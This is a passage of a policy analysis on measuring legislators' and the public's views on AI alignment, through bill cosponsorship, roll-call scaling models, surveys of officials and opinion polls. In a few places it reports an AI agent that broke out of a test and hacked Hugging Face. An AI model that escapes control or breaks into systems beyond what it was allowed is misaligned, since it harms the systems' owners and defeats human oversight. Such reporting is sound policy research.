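As the Kill Switch Act's name suggests, its supporters broadly want to be able to stop an AI system that escapes human control. But the bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it.

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face. Lieu's office presented the bill as a response to that breach and to the hacking abilities of two Anthropic models. The Department of Homeland Security would enforce the requirement that companies keep a means of shutdown, and could also order a company to use it.

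Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill's limits. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, and are offered to others. A reportable incident must also happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the incident left the test once the agent got out, but the wording leaves it unclear whether the bill would apply.

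Most cosponsors probably support the purpose of a bill rather than every definition in it. A researcher who codes the bill's text would record support for shutdown powers over commercial products, while one who codes the press release would record support for such powers over any AI that goes rogue.

### When a bill changes but its name does not

The FRONTIER Act shows why a list of a bill's supporters needs a date. The July text would require large developers to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. The largest would also need an outside organisation to assess their precautions at least every six months. The commerce secretary's orders against a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk would last 45 days at first, then 90 after a written finding. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, says a catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury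 to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

Six members put their names to that text, which would also stop states from adding substantive duties in areas such as audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan outlined a version that would override only state laws that offer weaker protection, leaving stronger ones in place. It would also require audits and disclosures about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Jay Obernolte, the lead Republican, had not signed on to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

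A table that listed Obernolte and Trahan only as "FRONTIER supporters" in December would hide a disagreement about state laws, and possibly one about self-improving AI. It would also make the revised FRONTIER Act look bipartisan, but Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the only bipartisan proposal of the three main ones then under discussion, the third being MONITOR.

A name missing from a bill can be just as misleading. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, the draft published in June. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Lieu and the other leaders of a Democratic commission on AI said that draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". A scorecard might count this as opposition to regulating AI, even though Lieu introduced the Kill Switch Act the following month and by late November was drafting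 a separate bill on testing and audits. Lieu has accepted in principle that federal rules could displace state ones, but objects to a federal standard that would prevent states from going further.

A proposal cannot have formal cosponsors until it is introduced as a bill. Representative Pramila Jayapal released a plan in October that would require AI companies to have a federal charter to operate. The plan is a framework and not an introduced bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), so its lack of cosponsors does not show what her colleagues think of it. The same is true of the SAFE AI Act while it remains a draft. Bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors who want to revive them will have to reintroduce them and gather cosponsors again.

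### Sincere support or cheap publicity

Cosponsoring a bill takes a member very little time and produces a press release and a line on a campaign website. Most bills never become law, so the member will probably never have to face the consequences. Of the 37 bills on Steptoe's list, only one, a package on children's online safety, had passed either chamber by August.

Timing is another reason to doubt that a bill shows its sponsor's position. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Democrats put forward a large number of AI proposals before the November elections, each presented as the way forward. Members had good reason to want their names on a proposal. But they may also have been preparing to govern, since they expected to win control of Congress, and did.

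Sponsoring a bill can be politically risky, however. Trahan had already faced significant pushback over the block on state laws when the June draft came out, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A member who only wanted good publicity would probably have picked a less divisive bill. Trahan's later revision removed much of what critics disliked, but the text doesn't show whether they had persuaded her or she had yielded to continued pressure.

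A series of acts is better evidence of a legislator's position than one signature. Moran introduced the incident reporting bill in June, before news of the Hugging Face breach, so it can't have been a reaction to that news. He joined Lieu on the Kill Switch Act in July and became a co-chair of a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation in November. He has also argued publicly that Republicans should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards if they want to win in 2028. Moran evidently sees an electoral advantage in the issue, but he may also hold the view sincerely.

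Joining the caucus would, on its own, be much weaker evidence of a politician's position. The more than two dozen House members who joined intend to protect American leadership in AI and reduce the technology's dangers, and few politicians would object to either aim.

Letters to officials also attract more names than bills do. On 13 May 2026, 35 members of Congress wrote to the National Cyber Director, the president's main adviser on cybersecurity. That is nearly six times as many as backed the FRONTIER Act at its launch. But a letter creates no legal duty for any company, and the director's job is to protect computer networks, so a signature is weak evidence of a member's views on misalignment or any of the six proposals.

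Among the bills close to alignment, the one with the most named backers is also one of the mildest. It would relax competition law so that AI companies could share information about security risks, or agree to delay or limit the release of dangerous models. Lau and colleagues list eleven sponsors, seven Republicans and four Democrats, including Obernolte, Trahan, Lieu and Moran. The bill would allow companies to slow down together without requiring them to, which probably helps explain its appeal.

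A committee chair's choices can be more revealing than a cosponsor's. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". The Kill Switch Act was in the Homeland Security Committee, so the remark did not commit him to act on it. The FRONTIER Act, which has its own suspension power, was in Guthrie's committee, and scheduling a hearing or a vote on it would have been much stronger evidence of his priorities.

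Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of the 100 members of a chamber are seriously worried about losing control of AI. Six of them cosponsor a particular bill, as do eight of the other 80, who like the publicity or owe the sponsor a favour. The chance that a cosponsor is worried is then 6 out of 14, or 43 per cent, which is more than double the 20 per cent for all members. Among the 86 who do not sign, 14 are worried, or 16 per cent. In this example, signing is useful evidence of worry, even though most signers are not worried, but not signing hardly changes the estimate.

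### How a vote places legislators on a line

Votes avoid one weakness of cosponsorship, because nearly every member present has to choose. Political scientists use the choices to place legislators on a line, such as one from left to right. A standard model gives the probability that a legislator votes yes:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(bθ - a)))

Here θ (theta) is the legislator's position on the line. Suppose higher values mean more willingness to restrict advanced AI. The value of a measures how hard the proposal is to support, so a larger a means fewer yes votes. The value of b measures how strongly a legislator's position affects the vote. If b is zero, position makes no difference, and if b is negative, members at the low end are more likely to vote yes. The function exp raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets, which keeps the probability between 0 and 1.

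For a bill with b = 2 and a = 1, a legislator at θ = 0.5 has bθ - a = 0 and a 50 per cent chance of voting yes. At θ = 1.5 the chance is 88 per cent, and at θ = -1 it is 5 per cent. Researchers observe only the votes, so they estimate the positions and the values of a and b that best explain the whole record. They need many votes to do this well.

Some votes help much more than others. Write p for P(yes). When θ rises slightly, p changes at the rate b × p(1-p), so a vote is most sensitive to a legislator's position when p is near one half. Statisticians measure how precisely an observation pins down an unknown quantity by its information, which for θ works out as:

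information = b² × p(1-p)

If p is 0.5, p(1-p) is 0.25. If p is 0.99, it is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. This fits the common-sense view that a yes vote is weak evidence of any one legislator's position when almost everyone was going to vote yes anyway.

A scorecard therefore needs far more votes if they are lopsided. Suppose b is 1 and legislators' positions typically differ from the average by about 1. Placing a legislator with a standard error (the typical size of the mistake) of 0.5 requires total information of 1/0.5², or 4. That would take 16 evenly split votes, or about 404 votes that went 99 to 1.

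### Why the votes on AI reveal so little about alignment

The table applies the formula to four votes, using the share of members who voted yes as a rough estimate of p for each member. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports the 2025 vote, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports the energy vote. Lau and colleagues report the other two.

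| Vote | Result | p(1-p) | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, July 2025 | 99-1 | 0.01 | Removing a ten-year block on state AI laws from a larger bill |
| Senate, November 2026 | 73-25 | 0.19 | Advancing a bill on permits and energy costs, including those of data centres |
| House, July 2026 | 216-212 | 0.25 | The annual defence policy bill, with several AI provisions |
| House tax committee, July 2026 | 40-0 | 0 | The AI Tax Integrity Act |

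A unanimous vote gives no information about how members' positions differ, so a scorecard that used the committee vote would give all 40 members the same mark. The 99-1 Senate vote has nearly the same problem. It also combined different motives, because a senator could have wanted to protect state laws on chatbots, copyright or catastrophic risk, or simply objected to the federal government overruling the states.

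The defence bill vote provides little information about views on alignment, even though the House split almost evenly and p(1-p) was therefore near its maximum. The bill covered about $1.15 trillion of spending, and as with the 2024 defence bill, the AI provisions were a small part of the whole. They dealt with human command of AI weapons and the reporting of AI incidents in the Pentagon. On a line that measures views on alignment, b is therefore close to zero, and b² is closer still. If b were 0.1 instead of 1, the even split would carry only a hundredth of the information, less than a 99-1 vote on a question that did divide members by their views on alignment.

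An even split can also mislead if it falls exactly along party lines, because the vote then separates the parties but cannot rank the members within them. Adding ordinary votes on taxes or immigration does not solve this, because the model places members on the scale that best explains all the votes together, and in Congress that scale mostly reflects party. Lieu and Moran would be far apart on it even though they wrote the Kill Switch Act together.

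Researchers can put cosponsorship into the same model by treating a signature as a yes and its absence as a no. Six of 435 House members put their names on the FRONTIER Act, which gives a p(1-p) of about 0.014, roughly one-eighteenth of the value for an even split. Treating a missing signature as a no is also a bad assumption, since many members who haven't signed a bill have never considered it.

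Votes that gave better evidence of politicians' positions were scarce in 2026 because few AI bills reached the floor. Eleven bills based on the Great American AI Act cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Those bills dealt with matters such as research, while the FRONTIER Act was still in another committee. "I haven't seen a serious AI bill come to the floor yet," said Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat whose concerns include AI systems that pursue aims their operators did not intend.

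Even a vote on the whole FRONTIER Act would be hard to interpret, because members would be deciding on audits, suspension powers and limits on state laws at once. Recorded votes on separate amendments would be far more useful. If the House voted separately on removing the commerce secretary's power to suspend a model and on removing the limits on state laws, a researcher could distinguish a member who feared federal control of AI companies from one who wanted California to keep its own rules.

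## Surveys of officials

Bills and votes don't record most legislators' views on alignment. Researchers can collect these views by asking many officials the same question and promising not to publish their names. Officials may still not reply, and those who do may be the ones who already care about AI.

### Why a confidential answer may differ from a public one

An official who speaks in public has to think about voters, donors and party leaders. A Republican who fears that humans will lose control of AI, for example, may keep quiet to avoid contradicting Trump, but can answer a confidential survey honestly with almost no risk. Conversely, a senator who wins attention by warning of extinction may privately think it very unlikely.

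Surveys also produce answers that are rare in the public record. Politicians seldom give a probability in speeches that humans will lose control of AI, but many officials will give one in a survey.

Anonymity doesn't guarantee sincere answers. Officials know that the totals will be published, so someone who wants a bigger budget for cyber defence has a reason to rate cyber threats highly. Officials who have never thought about a question will often answer it anyway. Because the names stay secret, outsiders can't compare respondents' answers with their speeches. To measure directly how officials' public and private answers differ, researchers would have to ask a random half of a group to answer on the record and the other half in confidence.

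### Why officials are hard to sample

Members of Congress are hard to survey because there are only 535 of them and their aides guard their time. For Pew Research Center's *Washington Leaders Wary of Public Opinion*, interviewers spoke in person to 81 members, about 15 per cent of Congress, between October 1997 and February 1998.

Local officials are far more numerous, but nobody keeps a complete list of them. *Developing a Sample Frame from Multiple Sample Frame Sources* had to combine five sources to list state and city leaders in ten sectors. Its survey approached 17,400 organisations and received 5,450 replies. Part-time officials are especially hard to reach because they often have no public office space or full-time staff, according to *From Data to Diversity*, a report by CAWP, a research centre on women in politics at Rutgers University.

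Many researchers survey staff instead of politicians. Urban Affairs Review's *What is the future of survey-based data collection for local government research?* looked at 176 surveys of city and county officials and found that over 70 per cent targeted unelected employees. In Washington, Punchbowl News and LSG's *The Canvass 2025* (2025) drew on five surveys of chiefs of staff, legislative directors and other senior congressional aides. Aides' opinions matter because aides draft bills and advise on votes. But aides may give their own opinion or guess at the member's, and they don't have to run for election.

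A broad label for a survey's respondents can hide how few of them hold office. POLITICO and Purple Strategies' *Post-Election Survey* (2025) used a panel of "influential decision-makers", but only 63 of its 460 responses came from people in government.

The four surveys below are the main ones about AI. They differ in their respondents and in how closely their questions relate to alignment.

| Group | Dates | Who received an invitation | Who answered | Closest question to alignment |
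|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local US elected officials | Spring 2022 and spring 2023 | Random samples from places with over 1,000 residents | 524, then 504 | Would rules making AI "safe, robust, and fair" benefit the country? |
| US national security practitioners | April to July 2026 | 350 people found through professional networks and referrals | 111 | How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? |
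| US federal policymakers, senior staff and "key opinion formers" | February to April 2026 | Not published | 2,060 | None published |
| UK MPs | May 2023 | Not published | 108 | None among the listed topics |

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys with the same questions, one from about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and the other from about six months after. The samples came from CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys county, municipal and township officials.

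| Agreed that "AI should be regulated by the government" | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

Chance alone can't plausibly explain the overall rise of 18 points, because with samples of this size the standard error of the difference between the two years is about three points. A change in the sample's party mix can't explain it either, because the 2023 sample was slightly more Republican. The evidence that Republicans moved further than Democrats is weaker, since Hatz and colleagues tested for this and found no statistically significant difference. CivicPulse drew a new sample each year, so the figures show change among officials as a group, not in individual officials.

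The statement does not specify what the government should regulate. To get more detail, the researchers showed each official five of fifteen specific policies, so only about 340 officials judged each one. Of those asked, 72 per cent thought the country would benefit from regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are "safe, robust, and fair", though someone who cared only about biased hiring software could agree with that. Stricter data privacy rules had more support, at 80 per cent.

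Support for the specific policies did not change significantly between the two years. Officials may have become more supportive of regulation in general without deciding what it should do, but the smaller sample for each policy also made any change harder to detect.

Some of the agreement was probably loosely held. Just over half of the officials said they did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, yet the form gave them no "don't know" option for the regulation statement. (The paper describes 19 per cent of answers to it as "don't know", but these were presumably neutral answers.)

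The officials probably answered the survey themselves, since many part-time officials have no staff to do it for them. It is harder to know whether they were typical. In the paper's comparison, the sampled municipalities were fairly similar to municipalities overall, with a median Democratic vote share in 2022 of 42 per cent, compared with 40 per cent. For townships, the figures were 48 and 39 per cent. But even where the places were typical, the officials who responded may have been unusually interested in AI.

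These results show how quickly officials' attitudes changed after one striking product appeared, but they are now out of date, because the second survey ended three years before the incidents and bills of 2026.

### National security practitioners on losing control

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, came much closer to asking about alignment. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked respondents when they expected AGI and how likely AI was to escape human control. They offered $150 for a completed survey. Of the 111 respondents, 16 answered in an interview, where people may feel more pressure to give respectable answers.

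The institute's 350 invitees do not represent any larger group, because it started with people its staff knew or heard about. About 32 per cent of them took part. NORC, a US research organisation, reported a lower response rate of 7.7 per cent for one of its polls of the American public, but it starts by choosing households at random.

Some 87 per cent of respondents had worked in the US government, and 93 per cent had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, but few were legislators. About 16 people, or 17 per cent of those with government experience, had served in Congress, and this includes staff and employees of its support agencies. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important issue.

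The median forecast was 2032 for AGI and 2038 for superintelligence, though twenty respondents said that AGI would never lead to superintelligence. The median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, but respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half of answers running from 15 to 75 per cent.

Some respondents also struggled with numerical forecasts. The form asked for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of each development. Nineteen of the 111 gave years in an impossible order, such as a 90 per cent year earlier than the 50 per cent year. The researchers corrected two, which were exact reversals, and kept only the middle forecast from the other 17.

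The phrase "outside human control" is also ambiguous, since it could cover anything from a single agent escaping for a day to a permanent loss of control. Answers to other questions suggest that many respondents had something short of disaster in mind, so the 33 per cent figure is not an estimate of existential risk. Only 26 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1 per cent.

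Misuse worried these practitioners more than misalignment did. When they ranked threats to national security, 72 per cent put misuse by adversaries in their top three, compared with 39 per cent for people gradually ceding agency to AI. Still, none of the 42 people who answered an optional section on cybersecurity was highly confident that people could rein in an AI system once it had gone beyond its assigned task on computer networks. Nearly half said this would depend entirely on how the system was built and used.

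Of the 56 people who gave usable answers about both the risk of an AI catastrophe and the level of risk they considered acceptable, 34 (61 per cent) put the risk at or above that level. Those 34 are 31 per cent of the full sample. Respondents chose ranges, and nine of the 34 chose the same range for both answers. Someone who chose "1 to 5 per cent" twice might put the risk at 2 per cent and the limit at 4. Only the other 25, or 45 per cent of the 56, clearly placed the risk above their limit. A heading in the report's appendix nevertheless states that "most experts" did so.

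Speakers at the survey's launch described its results even more loosely. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but only about a quarter put the chance at 75 per cent or more. Another speaker said that 70 per cent thought AI already meaningfully raised the risk of biological weapons. In the report, 33 per cent thought so and a further 37 per cent expected it within two to three years, in a section that only 25 people answered.

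The Future of Life Institute, which paid for the survey, also hosts a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its head of AI and national security said the results showed "how concerned the national security community is", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*. The sample can't support a claim about the whole community, but it is decent evidence that many experienced people who already work on AI took loss of control seriously before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, six days after the survey closed.

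### Who counts as a policymaker

Penta Group, the consultancy that also scored election candidates, ran a survey almost twenty times as large. Penta reported that 51 per cent of its 2,060 respondents put AI among the three areas most in need of additional federal regulation. Cryptocurrencies and other digital assets came next with 34 per cent, followed by healthcare costs with 27 per cent.

This is good evidence that AI ranked high on Washington's regulatory agenda, but it reveals little about officials' views on alignment. A respondent could choose AI because of chatbots used by children, fake videos or lost jobs. Respondents also had to compare areas, so even someone who wanted very little new regulation could put AI first.

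The larger difficulty is that it is unclear who the 2,060 respondents were. Congress has 535 members, so at least 1,525 respondents, or 74 per cent, were not members, and the true share was probably far higher. Penta Group's *Using Data in Advocacy, Communications, and Public Affairs* (2024) lists chiefs of staff, committee staff and legislative directors as examples of policymakers on Capitol Hill. The 2026 survey also included "key opinion formers", who may not work in government.

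Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* omitted that detail, describing the respondents as federal policymakers and senior staff. Axios reported that six in ten used AI at least once a day, and that 40 per cent used it to write or edit statements, memos and reports. Aides write most such documents, so the second figure may mainly reflect their use of AI rather than that of members of Congress.

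Comparisons between years have the same weakness. Axios reported that the share who said AI informed their views rose from 17 per cent in 2025 to 27 per cent in 2026. Yet Penta Group's *Reputation, Regulation and Relationships* (2025) described the previous year's survey as covering "hundreds" of senior policymakers. If the 2026 survey sampled a wider group of people, that may explain part of the rise.

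### Why a larger sample does not cure non-response bias

Increasing the number of respondents reduces random error but not non-response bias, which arises when the people who answer differ from those who don't.

Suppose 40 per cent of officials are worried about losing control of AI. A survey on the subject interests them, so 30 per cent of them reply, compared with 10 per cent of the others. If researchers invite 1,000 officials, they hear from 120 of the 400 who are worried and 60 of the 600 who are not. Two-thirds of the replies then come from worried officials.

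| Invited | Answered | Worried, among those who answered | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 180 | 67% | ±7 points |
| 10,000 | 1,800 | 67% | ±2 points |
| 100,000 | 18,000 | 67% | ±0.7 points |

The largest survey has the smallest margin of error, but its estimate is still 27 points too high. A random sample of 100 officials who all replied would have a margin of about ten points, but it would be centred on the correct figure of 40 per cent.

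The size of the error follows from a short formula. The odds of something are the share of people for whom it is true divided by the share for whom it is not, so 40 per cent corresponds to odds of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Then:

odds among those who answer = true odds × (response rate of the worried / response rate of the others)

Here that is 0.67 × 3 = 2, or two worried respondents for every one who is not worried. The formula does not include the number of invitations.

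Penta's 51 per cent has a margin of error of about two points by the usual calculation. But if people who considered AI a priority were one and a half times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true figure would be 41 per cent. There is no reason to think the ratio was that high. Penta asked about many subjects, from vaccines to plastics, so interest in AI was a weaker reason to take part than in the national security survey. But nobody outside the company can check the ratio without response rates for different groups.

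By the same formula, the rise in local officials' support for regulation looks more reliable than the level in either year. If supporters had been twice as likely as others to reply in both 2022 and 2023, both percentages would be too high, but support would still have risen a lot. Differences in who replied could explain the whole rise only if supporters' likelihood of replying, relative to others', had more than doubled in a year. ChatGPT may have made the survey more attractive to people worried about AI, but an effect that large seems unlikely.

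Pollsters often try to correct a sample by weighting it, or counting some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population on known traits such as party or age. This works only if those traits explain who replied. In the example above, if worried officials in each party were three times as likely to answer as their colleagues, the weighted sample could match each party's share of officials exactly and still overstate how many officials are worried.

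### Members of parliament

The polling company YouGov surveyed 108 British MPs, about a sixth of the Commons, in May 2023 for Appraise, a network of people who work on AI policy. The sample was representative of the House, according to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). Of the MPs surveyed, 44 per cent felt optimistic about AI, but only 23 per cent felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society.

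Even fewer MPs, 6 per cent, thought existing regulators had the skills and expertise to govern AI, according to Carter's *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI*. Carter found hardly any difference between Conservative MPs (7 per cent) and Labour MPs (6 per cent). If the parties took part in proportion to their seats, these percentages represent about four Conservatives and two Labour members, far too few to compare the parties.

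The topics Appraise lists include jobs, fairness, the pace of development and particular uses of AI. DIGIT reported that 67 per cent of the MPs surveyed were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content and 46 per cent with AI decisions on credit scores and insurance premiums. None of this shows whether they thought people could keep control of very capable systems. The survey took place online, so an aide could have filled it in for an MP. The 2024 general election has since replaced roughly half of the Commons.

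Surveys that cover the rest of Europe mix officials with other people, as Penta's American survey does. Penta Group's *Penta Policy Insiders* drew on more than 600 people from the European Parliament, the European Commission, national capitals and policy experts in Brussels. The research firm Povaddo (2026) asked policy professionals in the United States and Europe about AI regulation and "broader existential concerns", which sounds closer to alignment. But policy professionals need not hold public office, and the full report costs $500.

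No good survey of British legislators on alignment exists, though one would be practical to run. Savanta's *Deliberative Democracy Polling* (2026) surveyed 100 MPs in about five weeks in autumn 2025, and 100 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures in up to twelve weeks. The MPs' answers were weighted by party, region, age, length of service and how marginal their seats were. A pollster could run a similar survey asking MPs in confidence whether they expect superintelligence, fear losing control of it and would support a ban. Recording which respondents had signed ControlAI's statement would also show how far the signers' views differ from those of other MPs.

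## What polls of the public show

Ordinary adults are far easier for pollsters to reach than legislators, and at least five national polls asked Americans about AI between 13 and 27 September 2026. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, want the government to keep it under human control and support safety rules for the companies that build it. Polls are much less reliable at showing which rules they want. In one survey, support for a ban on more powerful AI was 63 per cent or 21 per cent, depending on the alternative offered.

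### Pace, control and extinction

In an October 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, 64 per cent of US adults said AI was developing "too fast". Another 27 per cent said the pace was "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Majorities already held this view before the autumn's alarming news. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63 per cent in February, and YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent gave that answer to a similar question in May.

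AP-NORC also found that about eight in ten adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Human control is close to the definition of alignment, but few people would call it unimportant when no downside is mentioned. Still, respondents did not give high importance to every goal they were asked about. About as many did so for protecting workers, but about half did so for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China.

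The public worries more about misuse of AI than about misalignment, as did the national security practitioners surveyed earlier in the year. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of adults were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, found that majorities worried about both, but more people worried about misuse.

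On extinction, three polls in 2026 produced very different headline figures.

- Quinnipiac found 73 per cent "very" or "somewhat" concerned that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival". It surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*.
- A Politico poll of 2,064 adults in mid-September offered grades of risk. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, which adds up to 63 per cent.
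- The Argument, a magazine, asked 3,008 registered voters around the start of June whether extinction because of AI was likely, and 27 per cent said it was, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

The polls asked different questions, so their figures don't conflict. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent could tell Quinnipiac they were somewhat concerned, tell Politico's pollster the risk was moderate, and tell The Argument that extinction was unlikely. The Express Tribune's headline *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) is accurate about the Politico poll, but readers could easily take it to mean that most Americans expect this to happen.

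Poll questions about regulating AI usually do not specify what the regulation is for. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, asked 1,330 adult citizens whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that 65 per cent said too little, 26 per cent about the right amount and 8 per cent too much.

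### What has changed since 2021

Public opinion of AI has become more negative since 2021. Pew Research Center has asked every year since then whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives the yearly results.

| Year | More concerned | Both equally | More excited |
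|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, within a year of ChatGPT's release. Local officials' support for regulation also jumped between spring 2022 and spring 2023. Since 2023 the national figure has hardly changed, but concern among adults under 30 has kept rising, reaching 55 per cent in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

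Answers to other repeated questions have changed more recently. In surveys by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 per cent in 2025 to nearly 40 per cent in 2026, Semafor reports. Attitudes had improved over the previous two years, according to Gallup (2026). One of the largest recent changes was in the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities, which rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University (2026).

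Pew's latest survey ended three weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so it can't show how people reacted to that or to Jacob Coxon's resignation. Two questions that other pollsters have asked again since then show no clear jump in negative views of AI. In late September, 53 per cent of adults told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Reuters and Ipsos found that 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Chance could easily produce a three-point rise between two samples of about 1,300 people. But both questions are about AI's ordinary effects, so they could miss an increase in fear of losing control of it.

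### How the alternatives change the answer

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys for Our World in Data, a research website. In all five, more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively. The shares varied, partly because some surveys offered a middle answer. When Pew offered "equally concerned and excited", 37 per cent chose it.

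Support for stopping AI development varies much more, as three polls from September 2026 show.

| Source | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Straits Times (Reuters/Ipsos poll) | Is slowing AI development good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad, the rest unsure or no answer |
| The Blaze (Politico poll) | Pause development to reduce risks, or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
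| Quinnipiac University | Four options for what US companies should do | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

Support for a pause was 48 per cent in Politico's poll and 30 per cent in Quinnipiac's, so campaigners for and against a pause could each quote the figure that suits them. The gap is probably because Quinnipiac offered slowing down as an option, which must have attracted many people who would have chosen a pause over carrying on as before.

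Support for an AI policy can depend on the alternative offered. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. One was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, to last until research proved them safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 per cent to 21 (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Support for banning local data centres fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the alternative was a data centre whose AI had to follow safety rules instead of one with no AI rules.

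Many voters who chose the ban therefore wanted some form of control and chose the ban because it was the only one offered. Someone who cites the 63 per cent as support for Bernie Sanders's bill leaves out the option that most of them preferred.

Mentioning a drawback can also reduce support, though not always. In a September 2025 poll of 2,000 adults for Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, 76 per cent said AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before release. Only 54 per cent chose more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress", while 23 per cent preferred faster progress with less oversight and 23 per cent were unsure, according to Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025). A year later, Quinnipiac also mentioned slower AI progress in its question and found 86 per cent in favour of making companies meet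 independent safety standards.

Part of that difference may be a real change in opinion, but the question format probably matters too. Quinnipiac asked people to support or oppose one proposal, so anyone worried about slower progress could express that only by opposing safety standards, whereas Demand Progress gave them an attractive alternative.

Competition with other countries is the drawback of caution that politicians mention most, but it affects public opinion less than they might expect. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23 per cent said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025 eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach, while two in ten favoured rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.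 But CBS found that most Americans thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. People can want both caution and a lead over China, and politicians on either side can cite a majority that agrees with them.

### Polls that campaigners pay for

AIPI's best-known result is that 86 per cent of likely voters want a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems. When AIPI published its first survey, Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) noted that the organisation favours a cautious approach to AI. AIPI therefore had an interest in a high number.

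The off-switch question was likely to get high agreement because it asked people to agree or disagree and mentioned no drawbacks or arguments against the idea. It also did not specify a mechanism, as AIPI acknowledges. An off switch could mean cutting the power to a data centre, withdrawing customers' access to a model or restricting the chips it runs on. The 86 per cent agreement is therefore weak evidence of support for the terms of the Kill Switch Act.

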